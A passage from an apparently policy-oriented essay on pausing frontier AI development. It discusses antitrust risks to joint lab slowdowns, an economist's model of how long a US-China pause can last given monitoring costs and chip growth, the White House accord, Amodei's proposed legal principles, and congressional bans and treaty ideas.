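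The rule of reason is about competition, so safety may not count as a defence. Felstead describes an association of engineers that banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. But a lab's lawyers have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

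The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs its own contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
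| Congress requires labs to stop at certain capability thresholds | Largely gone, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

The arrangement with the least legal risk has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter but, as Felstead recounts, no lab paused. Firm commitments, a duty to notify the other labs, verification and penalties make an arrangement more likely to work, but they also increase the legal risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists. If labs gave signed promises to a third party so that none had to go first, those promises would be very strong evidence for a plaintiff.

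Without an agreement, each lab can still announce its own delay, as Anthropic did, and publish its safety research for others to use. Shared standards for how to test a model should also be fairly safe legally if each lab remains free to decide what to do with the results. A standard that forbids anyone to go past a certain capability, like the one OpenAI proposes, looks much more like a limit on output. A conditional offer to slow down if others do is probably somewhere in between, because a rival's acceptance could turn it into an agreement.

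Altman believes safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Felstead's analysis supports him on each lab's own work, but it doesn't solve the problem of a joint slowdown, for which the labs would most need an exemption.

Felstead proposes two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines explaining when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The agencies have already opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. Guidelines would reassure labs about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A law ordering labs to stop at specified thresholds would be a cleaner remedy, but in June Felstead considered it the least likely in the near term. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants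 a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, which partly answers critics like Sacks and Gomez who fear a cartel.

### China and the time to respond

A law could bind every American lab, but Chinese labs would be free to continue. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger, especially when judged by whether China would go on to advance the frontier by itself. A country that advances mostly by learning from the leader will slow down when the leader stops.

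Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that includes this effect. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country and a follower are both developing AI. Capability is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower at about −0.058, which puts it six months behind. The follower's monthly progress is:

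> own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader. At the start, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research about 0.0014, so 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower kept up this pace, it would close the gap in just under 8 months. In the model it takes 12 months, because the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows. A country that halts alone with a six-month lead is therefore caught after twice that time.

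Gan then models whether both countries could agree to pause. They freeze their capabilities and continue safety research, which reduces the risk of catastrophe for both and saves them development costs. Each is still tempted to advance in secret, so they have to pay for monitoring. The agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

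The less time a country has to respond if the other one cheats, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret, inspectors have plenty of time to notice and the leader has time to restart its own work.

This is where computing power matters. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so their computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so that four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every year, even though neither country is using it to improve its models. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a cheat can go:

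| Months into the pause | Computing power (start = 1) | Research capacity (start = 1) | Time the follower needs to catch up in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 18.9 | about 8.9 | about 3 | 6.89 months |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 5.74 months |

After two years, the follower's own research would initially add about 0.0056 a month to its capability instead of 0.0014, while diffusion would add the same amount as before. The capability gap would be the same size, but the follower could cross it in less than half the time.

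In Gan's example, 6.89 months is the point at which deterring a cheat costs as much as the countries gain from cooperating, so the agreement can last 18.9 months. The precision is misleading because the result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, no agreement is possible. If both countries also do verified safety research, the limit rises from 18.9 to 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

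Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate of what the United States and China can do. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from the first milestone to the second in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan treats that probability as the top of a range. The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring, but governments may care more about the secrets inspectors could learn. It also assumes that the time to respond to a secret advance by the leader stays fixed at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the agreement could fail sooner.

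Even while an agreement is possible, the countries may not reach one, because racing remains a stable outcome for both, much as in the assurance game between two labs. The limit exists because the countries keep adding chips, which shortens the time to respond. A treaty that froze the number of chips as well as the training of models would remove this part of the problem. Better algorithms could still shorten the time, but Gan's model doesn't include separate improvements in algorithms during a pause.

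### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei noted in November that it also recommends measures similar to embedding evaluators.

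The accord's main advantage is that all of these companies signed it. A lab that pays for an auditor is at less of a disadvantage if its competitors pay for one too. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. It also deals more with how companies should supervise their work than with how fast they may go. Trump, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all oppose an industry-wide slowdown, and they would be unlikely to have signed if they thought the accord required one. The accord may still make it easier to limit the pace of development later, because an auditor who already knows a company would be well placed to check that it complies.

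### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He based it on five principles, which Diario TI describes in detail:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
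- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A waiting period.** Companies could not use a much more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
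- **Pacing.** A model above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would set the thresholds.

Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he doesn't say where they should be. He writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and compares the rules he wants with those for aviation and medicines.

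A law like this would remove most of the obstacles to an American lab slowing down. Its American rivals would have to slow down too. Directors could tell shareholders that the law required it. Antitrust law would mostly stop being a problem, because the labs would be obeying Congress rather than making an agreement with each other. The labs would still have to pay for their chips, but so would all their competitors.

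A waiting period of 60 or 90 days would have a much larger effect than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Suppose a lab finishes a frontier model every three months, and each new model would double the speed of its research. With a 60-day wait, the lab would lose about 30 days of progress out of every 91, or a third. With a 90-day wait, it would lose about 45 days, or half, because it would almost always be doing capability research with the previous generation. If each new model made research only 20% faster, it would lose about 10 days with the shorter wait and 15 with the longer one.

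Gan's model gives a reason to be cautious about using such a rule in only one country. If the follower is racing, a delay before new models can help with research, or a monthly ceiling on risk, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk for the world as a whole. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when models are very capable, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful ones. The result depends on the scenario's assumptions, including that the follower does safety research half as productively as the leader. Still, it suggests that Congress should pair a waiting period with measures that slow down other countries.

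Amodei proposes controls on AI chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. In the model, anything that slows the follower's research, or reduces what it learns from the leader, gives the leader more time. Diario TI reports that the United States has already tightened its rules on remote access, which led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia.

Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would be strict enough. The major labs already test their models and let outsiders do so, and he sees no explanation of what would happen after a bad result. He also thinks a company such as xAI or Meta could write a risk report that satisfied the law without taking the exercise seriously. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has nearly the opposite worry. According to Freedom Bunker, he objected that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none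 on how to align the officials who could switch it off. Clear procedures and a right of appeal would help, though appeals would also let labs delay a halt.

Other critics compare the essay with Anthropic's lobbying. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that the company lobbies for minimal oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft bill from October would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The draft would also override state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have drafted what it thought Congress would accept. The version its lobbyists support next year will be better evidence of its position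 than either document.

Congress may be more receptive by then. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. A president who has promised never to stifle AI could still veto any that Congress passes.

### Bans, talks with China and a treaty

Some members of Congress want to go further than Amodei. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

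Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. The disagreement is partly about what happens after a waiting period. Under Amodei's plan, a lab that meets the standards may continue, so the plan is only as safe as the standards. A ban doesn't require anyone to know how to make superintelligence safe, but it does require a definition of superintelligence that inspectors can apply before anyone builds it.

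An American ban, like Amodei's law, would leave China free to continue. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be useful after a summer in which AI agents broke into several companies, but it doesn't limit what either country develops.

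Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while it continues to restrict China's access to chips. In Gan's model, the restrictions make an agreement easier to maintain, because a follower with fewer chips needs longer to catch up in secret. But Chinese negotiators may see the two aims as contradictory, and the model cannot represent a government that refuses to negotiate because of the restrictions.

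Groups such as ControlAI consider company pacing inadequate and want an international ban on superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has a more detailed proposal, Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and labs could train models only in audited clusters. Research would also become transparent.

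Rivals have made agreements like this before. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms, and nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Gan points out that each agreement relied on terms the parties could check, and that cooperation is easier when there are few parties and they have a lot at stake. A deal between two leading AI powers would have few parties and high stakes, but most methods for checking compliance need years of development, and small research projects are far easier to hide than missiles.

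Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example and nearly twice the duration in the version with cheaper monitoring. The plan could still work, because inspectors who audited every large cluster might detect cheating much sooner than the example assumes. A permanent ban would need monitoring that keeps getting cheaper, or a limit on chips as well as on training.
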